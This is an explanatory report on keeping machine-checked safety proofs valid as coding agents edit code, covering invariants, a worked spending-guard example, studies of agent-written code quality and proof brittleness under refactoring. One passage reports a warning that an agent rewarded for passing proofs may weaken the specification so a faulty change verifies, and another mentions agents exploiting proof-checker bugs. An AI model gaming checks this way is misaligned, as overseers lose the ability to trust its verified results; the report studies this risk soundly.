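# Keeping verified safety properties true as AI agents rewrite the code

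## What a machine-checked proof guarantees, and what a code change does to it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. A test checks the program's result on one input, while a proof covers every input and every order of events, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers have mostly reserved formal verification for software whose faults would be very expensive, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptography, because the proofs took years of expert work. Language models have greatly reduced that work. But a proof applies only to one exact version of a program. Coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code in a repository over many steps, now change programs many times a day, and after each edit the proof may no longer apply.

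### The four parts of a verification

The *implementation* is the code that will run. The *specification* is a formal statement of what that code must or must not do. The *proof* is a machine-readable argument that the implementation satisfies the specification. The *proof checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects the proof by testing each step against fixed rules of logic.

All four are easy to see in seL4, an operating system kernel (the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware). In *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), the implementation is 8,700 lines of C and the specification is an abstract description of the kernel's behaviour. The proof shows that the C code always follows that description, and the checker in a tool named Isabelle/HOL accepted it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or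 23 lines for every line of code. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code helped them write about 1.6 million lines of proof, which cover the kernel's behaviour down to single machine instructions.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect those 1.6 million lines, and they count this among the benefits of using agents. They could skip the inspection because a checker applies the same rules to every proof, whether it was written by an expert, a beginner or a language model that invents things, and rejects any step that does not follow.

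Nothing comparable protects the specification. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, the manual for the proof tool Lean, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean can check only the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

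A false statement cannot be proved, but other mistakes in a specification can pass the checker. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports an example from agent-written code for FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys. One routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. All the proof obligations, the logical statements that must be proved for verification to succeed, passed. Only ordinary tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault. Somebody therefore has to compare the specification with what people want, which the checker cannot do.

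### The trusted base

The specification is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has not been proved correct. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the rest of the trusted base for the seL4 kernel. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the hardware, which must work as the formal model predicts. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The logic and the prover are also on the list, but the project advises worrying about the other assumptions first because they are much more likely to cause problems.

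Later bug hunts support that advice. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library that ten agents wrote and proved in Lean. A Claude agent ran the library on random and malformed inputs 105 million times and found no memory errors in the library's own code. But it found two bugs outside the proofs, one in the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems, and one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, found thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with formal proofs. Nine were in code without proofs, but four were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

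Checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 someone published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's checker accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the cause was a programming error and the underlying logic was sound. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. An independent checker had also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug in a week-old version. Lean has since added four more checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. A false proof would now have to be accepted by several programs with different faults. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an agent exploit a checker bug unless someone explicitly asked it to (Breitner,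 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Even so, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and recommends its strictest check for them. A proof from an untrusted author is acceptable if the checker is sound and the author cannot alter the statement being proved without anyone noticing.

### Safety properties and inductive invariants

Many specifications consist of *safety properties*. A safety property rules out something bad in every run of the program, such as writing outside its own memory or letting an account go over its limit. It does not require the program to do anything good. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem, for example, restricts what may appear on the screen after a user types a command, and a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. They ran xv6 in an emulator to check that it does print.

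A program can run for any length of time, so nobody can go through its runs one by one. The standard solution is an *inductive invariant*, a condition on the program's state (the current values of its variables). Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, gives three requirements:

1. The condition holds in every initial state.
2. If the condition holds in some state and the program takes any one step, the condition holds in the next state.
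3. Wherever the condition holds, the safety property holds.

Requirements 1 and 2 together ensure that the condition holds at the start and in every state the program can reach, so by requirement 3 the safety property holds in all those states too.

Lamport adds that the safety property itself is seldom inductive. Take a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2. It never reaches 7, yet "the counter is not 7" fails requirement 2, because the condition allows 5, which the counter also never reaches, and a step from 5 leads to 7. The stronger condition "the counter is even" rules out 5 and meets all three requirements. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that in real proofs, too, the invariant is usually stronger than the safety property it is used to prove.

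Most of the work goes into requirement 2, which is also the requirement that code changes put at risk. About 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved for seL4 are about preserving invariants. An invariant about a shared data structure, such as the scheduler's queue, must be proved for the whole kernel because a stray write anywhere could corrupt the queue. Adding one operation therefore requires proving that it preserves every invariant, including those about data the programmer never meant to touch.

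People prove these obligations with two main kinds of tool. In a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an agent writes the proof, usually as a script of commands that split a goal into smaller goals, and a small program called the kernel checks it. With an *SMT-based verifier*, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, the programmer writes the specification next to the code and an automatic solver searches for the proof (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, the kind of logical problem such solvers handle). *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes how Dafny works. Dafny starts from the result the programmer wants and works backwards to compute what must be true before the code runs for it to produce that result. It sends the resulting formula to a solver, typically Z3, and the program passes if the solver shows that no values can make the formula false. This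 is convenient enough for heavy industrial use. Amazon Web Services, for example, used Dafny to verify its authorization engine, which handles a billion calls a second. The drawback is that more software has to be trusted. *AlgoVeri* (2026) points out that Dafny's guarantee depends on the solver, a massive program with a known history of bugs, while Lean depends on a small kernel and lets users construct by hand the steps that automation misses.

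### A spending guard

Suppose an AI agent can buy things for its owner, and a small program decides which purchases go through. The program stores two numbers, `spent` and `limit`, and `spent` starts at 0. All amounts are non-negative whole numbers.

```
approve(a):
    if spent + a <= limit:
        spent = spent + a
        return yes
    return no
```

The safety property is that `spent` never exceeds `limit`. This is one of the rare cases in which the property is itself inductive, so the proof takes three lines:

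1. At the start `spent` is 0 and `limit` is at least 0, so `spent` ≤ `limit`.
2. If the test passes, then `spent + a` ≤ `limit`, and `spent + a` is the new value of `spent`. If the test fails, nothing changes.
3. The invariant and the safety property are the same statement.

Even this proof has a trusted base, since it assumes that numbers have no upper bound. On a machine that stored each number in eight bits, the largest value would be 255. With `spent` at 90 and `limit` at 100, a request for 200 would bring the total to 290, which would wrap round to 34 and pass the test. The memory bug in Lean's runtime came from an addition that wrapped round in the same way.

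### Three changes to the guard

**Change A** tidies the code. A programmer moves the test into a helper function, `fits(a)`, which returns `spent + a <= limit`, and `approve` now calls `fits`. The guard approves and refuses exactly the same purchases as before, but the proof script may fail. If the script contains a command to consider separately the cases where `spent + a <= limit` is true and false, it stops with an error, because that expression is now hidden behind the call to `fits`. Adding a command that replaces `fits` with its definition would fix the script. In Dafny, the proof can also fail if the helper is a method and the programmer has declared nothing about its result, because the verifier relies only on such declarations. The tendency of proofs to fail after a harmless edit is called *proof brittleness*, and *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes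 it as common among SMT-based tools. After change A, **the property still holds but its proof is broken**.

**Change B** adds a fee and **makes the property false**. The test stays as it was, and the line after it becomes `spent = spent + a + fee`. Suppose `limit` is 100, `spent` is 90, the amount is 10 and the fee is 1. The test compares 90 + 10 with 100 and passes, and `spent` becomes 101. Line 2 of the proof would now have to derive `spent + a + fee` ≤ `limit` from `spent + a` ≤ `limit`, which does not follow, as this example shows. No sound proof exists, so the programmer has to correct the code, for instance by including the fee in the test.

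**Change C** adds a feature. Some purchases, such as hotel deposits, are agreed today and charged later, so a new operation, `reserve`, records them in a new variable, `pending`. It changes neither `spent` nor `limit`, so it trivially preserves the invariant and the old proof still passes. If `limit` is 100, `spent` is 90 and `pending` is 50, the owner is committed to paying 140. The theorem is still true, since 90 is less than 100, but **it no longer covers what the owner wanted**, which was a cap on everything the agent could commit. That would now require `spent + pending` ≤ `limit`. This growing gap between a specification and what people need from a changing program is called *specification drift*.

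The checker's result does not show which changes are harmful. It rejects the old proof after both change A and change B, though only change B put the owner's money at risk, and it passes change C, the most expensive of the three in this example. If an automatic check admitted changes to the shared code based only on this result, it would block a harmless tidy-up (A) and let through a 40% overspend (C). A failed check also does not determine what to do next. Whoever wrote change B could leave the faulty line in place and make the check pass by weakening the specification to `spent` ≤ `limit + 1000`. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent has an incentive to do this when its reward depends on the proof going through.

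Agents now write enough of the world's code to make this a practical problem. They started over 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Human reviewers are struggling to keep up. In a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*) found that coding agents lengthened review times and raised the share of changes that needed revision. Some of this code restricts or judges agents, such as a spending guard or con-leche, a program that Claude wrote and that now judges proofs by other models. Agents also built the checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026),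 which verify the answers of untrusted solvers. Reviewers found real defects in the specifications, and no human read the parsers on which the whole system relies.

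## How codebases change when agents keep modifying them

Long before coding agents, software in use rarely stayed the same. In 1980 the computer scientist Meir Lehman set out his laws of software evolution, based on the histories of earlier programs. According to the law of continuing change, a program in use must keep changing or it becomes steadily less useful. According to the law of increasing complexity, each change makes the program more complex unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. Agents could speed up that growth by adding code faster than anyone tidies it, but they could also do the tidying cheaply.

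The programs that turn a language model into a coding agent are an extreme case of continuing change. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied five of them, including Codex and OpenHands. These projects released 1.5 to 18 versions a week, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two established tools, the editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line program. They did not make more commits (recorded changes) per day than the older tools, so the main difference is how quickly changes reach users. The team also ran 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks, using the same language model throughout. The codebase kept growing, but later releases solved no more tasks than earlier ones and used nearly twice as much text from the model. The project's automatic checks caught none of the drops in quality that the team documented.

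### Measuring complexity

A common measure is *cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function, and in ordinary code this is one more than the number of decisions. The `approve` function of the spending guard has one `if`, so its complexity is 2. Suppose the owner asks for two more rules, one to freeze all spending and one to cap single purchases:

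```
approve(a):
    if frozen:
        return no
    if a > single_max:
        return no
    if spent + a <= limit:
        spent = spent + a
        return yes
    return no
```

There are now three decisions, so the complexity is 4. A call can end in four ways: spending is frozen, the purchase is too large, the purchase fits under the limit, or it does not. A tester has to try each case, and a proof has to cover them all. A related measure, *cognitive complexity*, also increases with nesting, because a decision inside a loop inside another decision is harder to follow than three decisions in a row.

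A large program can have high total complexity simply because it is large, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly complexity is spread across functions. It weights each function by its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. *Structural erosion* is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines and complexity 12, and four functions of 25 lines and complexity 3 each. The long function weighs 12 × 10 = 120 and the others weigh 3 × 5 = 15 each, so erosion is 120 / 180, or 0.67. The paper's other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

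### Agents that extend their own code

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems that grow in three to eight stages. One problem asks for a program that searches source code, at first only for text and simple patterns in Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches by the structure of the code and automatic fixes. At each stage the agent receives the new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The tests are hidden and check only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent can organise the code as it likes and then has to build on the result.

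Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a helper function for them. Duplicated code grew by 96% between the first and last stages, while the density of the wasteful patterns hardly changed. The agents copied existing code and added branches to functions that already had many, but the individual lines they wrote mostly did not get worse.

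For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Average erosion was 0.34 and average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 in the agents' code. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones. Human code also erodes, as Lehman would have expected, but erosion rose in only 53% of the repositories. The agents' erosion grew five times as fast per step, but this is only a rough comparison because a step in the benchmark is a whole new set of requirements, while a step in a repository is the gap between two randomly chosen commits.

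Telling the agents to write better code helped only partly. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also lowered the share of stages at which the model's program passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. With most models, the code started out cleaner but then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the prompt.

Giving agents measurements of their code as they work has a much larger effect. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) introduces a tool that runs after every turn in which an agent changes code. It lists the changed functions whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds 6 and asks the agent to simplify them. In comparison runs, agents received the same general advice on clean code just as often, but no measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 with the advice alone and almost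 zero with the measurements. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash were similar. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the advice alone lowered erosion by 0.38 to 0.05, which left little for the measurements to improve.

Some of this improvement comes from the way erosion is defined. If an agent split the long function in the example above into four pieces, erosion would fall from 0.67 to 0, although the program would still make the same eleven decisions. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by moving every helper function used only once back into its caller. Only 8–18% of the erosion difference on SlopCodeBench then remained for the three models other than Haiku. But the agents did more than rearrange code, since total branching in those three models' programs also fell by 14–21%. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions from DeepSeek and GLM, 17 involved dividing the code into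 named parts that could be tested separately.

The simpler code did not pass measurably more hidden tests. Each model's pass rates with and without the measurements were statistically indistinguishable, and one joint analysis of SlopCodeBench suggested a small loss. Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small for good structure to help, and say that pass rates on SlopCodeBench are close to saturation. The measurements also affected structure far less when agents updated existing projects to their next release, because most of the code already existed.

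### Projects that adopt coding agents

Most real projects resemble that last case, and people review at least some of what agents add to them. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. To cancel out general trends in open-source software, they compared changes in these repositories with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar repositories that had not adopted Cursor.

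Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a tool that looks for likely faults without running the code, rose by 30% and total cognitive complexity rose by 42%, and these increases lasted longer. Most of the increase came from having more code. In a second analysis that accounted for codebase size, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. So a project using Cursor was only slightly more complex than one of the same size without it, but it became large sooner. In the same analysis, growing complexity reduced the amount of code a project added later.

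*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the method to agents that open their own pull requests. Cognitive complexity rose by 35% in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools and by 43% in projects that already used an AI code editor. The second group gained almost no speed. But its complexity had begun to diverge from that of comparable projects two months before the first agent pull requests, so the agents cannot have caused all of the 43% increase.

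Neither study found a significant rise in duplicated code, whereas Orlanski and colleagues saw it nearly double. The different settings probably explain much of the gap. In a benchmark, the agent writes the whole program and nobody reviews it. In an established project, the agent adds to a large amount of older code, so its copies barely change the overall percentage. SonarQube also usually doesn't count a repeated block unless it has at least ten statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols of code), and many of the copied branches in a benchmark program are shorter than that.

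### How often agent-written code needs changing

So far the evidence does not show that people have to fix or replace agents' code sooner, as they presumably would if it were markedly worse. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. In the first month the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human ones, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. New features accounted for 22% of the commits to agents' files and 15% of those to human files, while bug fixes accounted for 12% and 17%. People made 83% of the later commits to agents' files, although this figure would include any agents' work that people committed under their own names.

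Sawada and colleagues caution that code that rarely changes is not necessarily good. Developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and some files may hardly be used.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) tracks 648,959 lines of code in 215 repositories. When every pull request counts equally, agents' lines are modified at a 17% lower rate than human lines. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the counting method. The lower rate appeared only with that weighting, and only for agents working under human supervision. Within two weeks of merging, people or agents had modified 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines, 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of the lines by Devin, a more autonomous agent. Whether to include folders of copied or generated code matters even more. These folders held about a third of the human lines and under 4% of the agents'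 lines, and including them raised the share of human lines modified by the end of 2025 from 30% to 50%. Agents' lines did not change sooner than human lines in the same repository under any of the study designs.

In the line-level data, however, corrections made up a slightly larger share of the commits that changed agents' lines (35.6%) than of those that changed human lines (32.5%), whereas Sawada and colleagues found a smaller share for agents' code. They sampled at most ten agent-written files from each repository and sorted commits into ten types, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Because the differences are small and in opposite directions, the safest conclusion is that agents' code and human code need correcting about equally often.

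Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, reached a similar conclusion. They searched for commits whose messages mention a fix, then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had introduced them. Among 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, those by agents were slightly less likely to contain a commit identified this way, but the difference was negligible. In an earlier test of the tracing method, only 39% of the commits identified had really caused a bug, and errors on that scale could hide a moderate difference in either direction. They also report that agents' pull requests are about as complex as human ones, but they measure complexity by the size and handling of a change, such as the number of files, lines and comments, so this does not contradict the findings about branching code.

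These results are not fully independent, because the studies by Agarwal, Sawada and Mazloomzadeh and their colleagues, and the work on line survival, all draw on AIDev, a single collection of pull requests. AIDev comes mainly from late 2024 and 2025, and the agents in it are much weaker than current ones. It covers only public projects, and most of the comparisons concern code that reviewers had accepted.

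### Whether one change makes the next one harder

Complexity matters mainly if it makes later work harder. The comparisons of pull requests, files and lines did not test this directly, but *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did. The study used 100 sequences of three tasks, each task a real change from the history of one of 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the code the project's developers had written up to that point and once from their own earlier code. The tasks, agent and tests were the same in both conditions, so any consistent difference had to come from the inherited code.

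The experiment tested five coding systems, each with two language models, and produced 1,996 pairs of results. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code, and the success rate fell for all ten combinations of system and model. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both conditions started from identical code, the own-code condition scored 1.8 points higher, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses.

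The loss was larger, at 14.0 points, when success also required passing every test from the earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues then separated cases where the agent's own starting code already failed earlier tests from cases where it passed them all. The percentages are the shares of tasks that ended with both the new and earlier tests passing.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Building on developers' code | Building on its own code |
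|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The middle row accounts for the whole disadvantage. Part of it is true by definition, since an agent that inherits a failing test and does not repair it cannot succeed. But these agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. For example, one agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent found its earlier code, reused the faulty method and failed again. When it started from the developers' version instead, it copied their correct method and passed.

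When the earlier tests passed, the agents' own code was as good a starting point as the developers'. Pan and colleagues also looked for features of an agent's earlier change that made the next task harder, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None made a detectable difference, but this analysis was based on only 36 failures.

This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that growing complexity slows projects down. But they followed whole projects for months, and most of those projects had human developers who had to understand the code. Pan and colleagues followed three changes, for which the developers' own solutions had a median length of 17 lines, and the same agent always did the next piece of work. Lehman's law describes what accumulates over years, so three small changes may be too few to show it. Complexity may also slow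 people more than it slows agents, which can reread a long function in seconds. No study here has compared how people and agents do when they take over the same code.

The experiment also made it difficult for agents to keep earlier tests passing because it never showed them the tests. In practice, an agent can usually run a project's existing tests and repair what it broke. The 14-point loss is therefore a better indication of the effect of undetected failures than of the loss to expect in well-tested projects.

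### What follows for verified code

None of these studies measured proofs, so their results apply to verified code only by inference. When a test of an earlier requirement fails, something that used to be true of the program has usually become false, as with the fee in change B to the spending guard. If the specification states that requirement, the old proof fails too, and the agent learns this immediately instead of building on the fault. This is a good reason to keep proofs next to code that agents modify. Agents almost never repaired inherited failures, but they could not see the failing tests, so this finding does not show that they would ignore a broken proof reported by a proof checker.

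A proof doesn't give this protection for behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. In another of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, in which an old function name no longer exists. The developers had redefined the name once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the places that the task touched, and its version passed all the tests for that task and the next. A proof about the original behaviour would have passed too. When newer code used the old name elsewhere in the file, eight of ten tests failed during an unrelated task.

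The finding that complex code did not hinder agents probably does not hold for proofs. An agent can often make a small change to a long function and pass the tests without understanding the rest. A proof about that function has to cover every path, so each extra branch adds a case, and each duplicated block may need the same argument again. These studies could not show how much larger the proof becomes, which depends on what it has to state.

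The survival figures also don't give the rate at which proofs would break. If about a tenth of new lines change within two weeks, the share of functions that change is probably higher, because changing one line changes the function. An edit elsewhere in the program can also break a proof, as with seL4's invariants. But edits tend to cluster, and many may leave the proofs intact.

Giving agents feedback on code complexity may break more proofs in the short term, even if the simplified functions are easier to verify afterwards. On SlopCodeBench, agents that received this feedback went back and edited 87–94% of the functions it listed, often by moving code into helpers. Change A to the spending guard was an edit of this kind.

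## Why small code changes break large proofs

A code change can create proof work for two reasons. It may require facts that nobody has proved yet, for example that a new kind of purchase also stays within the limit. Or the program may still satisfy its specification, and the proof fails only because it depended on how the code was written. The number of new facts a change requires depends mainly on the specification and the program's structure, while the second problem, called brittleness, depends mainly on the style of the proof and the tools that check it.

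### One invariant and forty operations

Suppose the spending guard has grown to 40 operations, including refunds, transfers and changes to the limit, and each has a proof that it preserves the invariant `spent` ≤ `limit`. When a programmer edits one operation, only that operation's proof needs redoing, because the other 39 proofs concern code that has not changed.

Changing the invariant takes much more work. After change C, which added reservations, the owner needs the stronger invariant `spent + pending ≤ limit`. Each of the 40 proofs assumes the invariant holds before an operation and shows that it holds afterwards, so a new invariant creates 40 new proof obligations. Weakening the invariant also creates 40, because each proof can then assume less.

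Many of the 40 will be easy, since an operation that changes none of the three variables cannot break the invariant. But some may be false, even though nobody has changed the code. Suppose `lower_limit(n)` sets the limit to `n` as long as `n` is at least `spent`. This always preserved the old invariant. But if `spent` is 60 and `pending` is 30, the owner can still lower the limit from 100 to 70. The check passes because 70 is at least 60, but the agent has committed 90 against a limit of 70. Somebody has to correct `lower_limit` before anyone can prove the new invariant.

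A program with 40 operations and 10 invariants has 400 such obligations. A new operation adds 10, and a new invariant adds 40. The seL4 team reported a similar contrast in 2009. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than one person-week. Adding single-use permissions for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but the new proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel now created and deleted permissions in new places, which broke existing invariants. Whenever the team changed an invariant, it had to prove the new version for the whole kernel.

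### Proof size and the seL4 record

Larger statements also need disproportionately long proofs. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and two other large software verifications in Isabelle, with about 215,000 lines of proof. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. The group's earlier work had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length.

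If this relation holds as a specification grows, the same addition requires more new proof in a large specification than in a small one. In arbitrary units, going from size 10 to 11 adds 21 to the proof (121 − 100), while going from 100 to 101 adds 201. This is only a rough guide, because Matichuk and colleagues compared different lemmas and did not follow single statements as they grew. People wrote all of those proofs, and agents may write theirs differently.

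The relation also makes it misleading to compare projects by lines of proof per line of code, as *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out. The ratio is meaningful only if proofs grow in proportion to code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agent-assisted proof of xv6 has about 240 lines of proof per line of code, while seL4's has 23. That makes the xv6 proof look ten times as wasteful, but it also covers more than seL4's.

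seL4 has the best-documented history of a large proof that people kept up to date. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that the original 200,000 lines had grown to about 500,000 by 2015. By 2017 there were over 600,000, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. Much of the growth came from new theorems, for example that one program cannot read another's data without permission, and that the compiled machine code matches the C code. The totals therefore do not show how much work went into maintenance alone. Klein, Andronick and colleagues put the cost of the verified kernel at about five times that of good ordinary engineering, though below that of full high-assurance certification.

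The seL4 developers have updated the proofs continually since 2009, mostly for new features, simpler interfaces and better performance. None of the updates were for fixing implementation bugs in the verified part, because it has had none. The developers have found the cost of re-proving hard to predict, and have asked people who want a verified feature outside the team's plans to pay for it.

### How module boundaries limit the work

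A programmer can keep the effects of a change local by giving each function a *contract*, a formal statement of what it requires and what it guarantees. In the spending guard, the contract of `fits(a)` could state that it returns true exactly when `spent + a <= limit`. The proof of `approve` then depends on this contract and not on the code inside `fits`. A programmer can rewrite that code in any way that still satisfies the contract, and only the proof of `fits` needs to be checked again. If the contract changes, the proof of every function that calls `fits` must also be checked again.

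Restricting access to data makes invariants easier to prove. If only three of the 40 operations can write to `spent`, `pending` and `limit`, the other 37 automatically preserve any invariant about those variables. C doesn't enforce such restrictions, so the seL4 proofs had to cover the whole kernel.

seL4 does have boundaries between layers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved the security properties about the kernel's abstract specification, separately from the proof that the C code follows it. If a programmer replaces a C routine with a faster one that behaves in the same way, the proof about the C code needs work but the security proofs do not. Within a layer, though, many proofs depend on one another. Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, count more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems in the seL4 project, with long chains of dependencies across files and modules.

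A boundary can also separate verified code from unverified code. An experimental Boeing helicopter used the seL4 kernel to isolate its critical software from a Linux system on the same computer. Professional attackers with full control of Linux could not break out of it. The kernel's proof does not depend on what the Linux side does, so programmers or agents could rewrite that side every day without having to redo the proof. The guarantee would cover only the isolation, not whether the rewritten code works.

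### Harmless refactorings that break proofs

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how often harmless edits like change A break proofs. They built their benchmark, RefactorProof, from VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. They applied five kinds of mechanical edit to the 185 programs that compiled, and kept an edited program only if Lean could prove that it returned the same result as the original for every input, which left 458 variants. They then checked the old proof against each new program, with the proof and specification byte-for-byte unchanged. The equivalence proofs were in separate files, so the old proofs could not use them.

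VERINA's developers had written reference proofs for 46 of the easier tasks. Mandiga and Li also used three language models specialised in Lean proofs, each of which proved between 26 and 31 of the original programs. The percentages below are averages over tasks.

| Edit | Reference proofs that still passed | Models' proofs that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result in a temporary variable before returning it | 100% | 100% |
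| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2% | 10–25% |
| Move the `else` branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 20–25% |
| Swap two operands, such as *a* + *b* to *b* + *a* | 18.2% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a condition and swap its two branches | 66.7% | 88–100% |

For the two edits that create helpers, which Mandiga and Li call structural, the combined survival rate was 4.3% for the reference proofs and 13.3–26.8% for the models' proofs.

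The failures come from *unfolding* the function, which means replacing its name with its definition. All but one of the 46 reference proofs begin this way. In the original guard, the command `unfold approve` exposes the inequality that later commands use. After change A, it exposes only the call to `fits`, because unfolding replaces only the names listed in the command. In a VERINA task about the last digit of a number, the reference proof stopped for this reason with the error "simp made no progress" (`simp` is Lean's general command for simplifying a goal).

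Some of the models' proofs avoided the problem by first stating that the function call equals the original expression, which Lean confirmed by computing both sides. Lean replaces names with their definitions as often as necessary during this computation, so an extra helper makes no difference. Proofs with this step survived structural edits in all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs.

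The same step is a weakness when an edit rewrites the expression itself. Changing `spent + a` to `a + spent`, for example, does not change the sum, but Lean cannot prove this for unknown values by computation alone. Under edits of this kind, proofs with the computation step survived in none of three tasks, while proofs that relied on `simp` survived in 17 of 19. The samples are small, but they suggest that no single style protects a proof against every harmless edit. Even when the same model wrote several valid proofs for the same task, they often survived different edits. An agent could perhaps write several proofs, test them against likely refactorings and keep the one that survives the most.

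On tasks that had both a model's proof and a reference proof, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often. This doesn't show that models write more durable proofs than experts do, because VERINA's developers wrote the reference proofs to confirm that the tasks were correct and had no reason to make them last.

Most of the structural failures were also easy to fix. Mandiga and Li added the name of the new helper to an existing command, as in `unfold approve fits`, and reran the proof. This repaired 51 of 54 eligible failures among the reference proofs and 58 of 85 among the models' proofs. The median repair changed two tokens on one line. A simple program could therefore repair the proofs broken by many harmless edits, which an automatic check would otherwise block.

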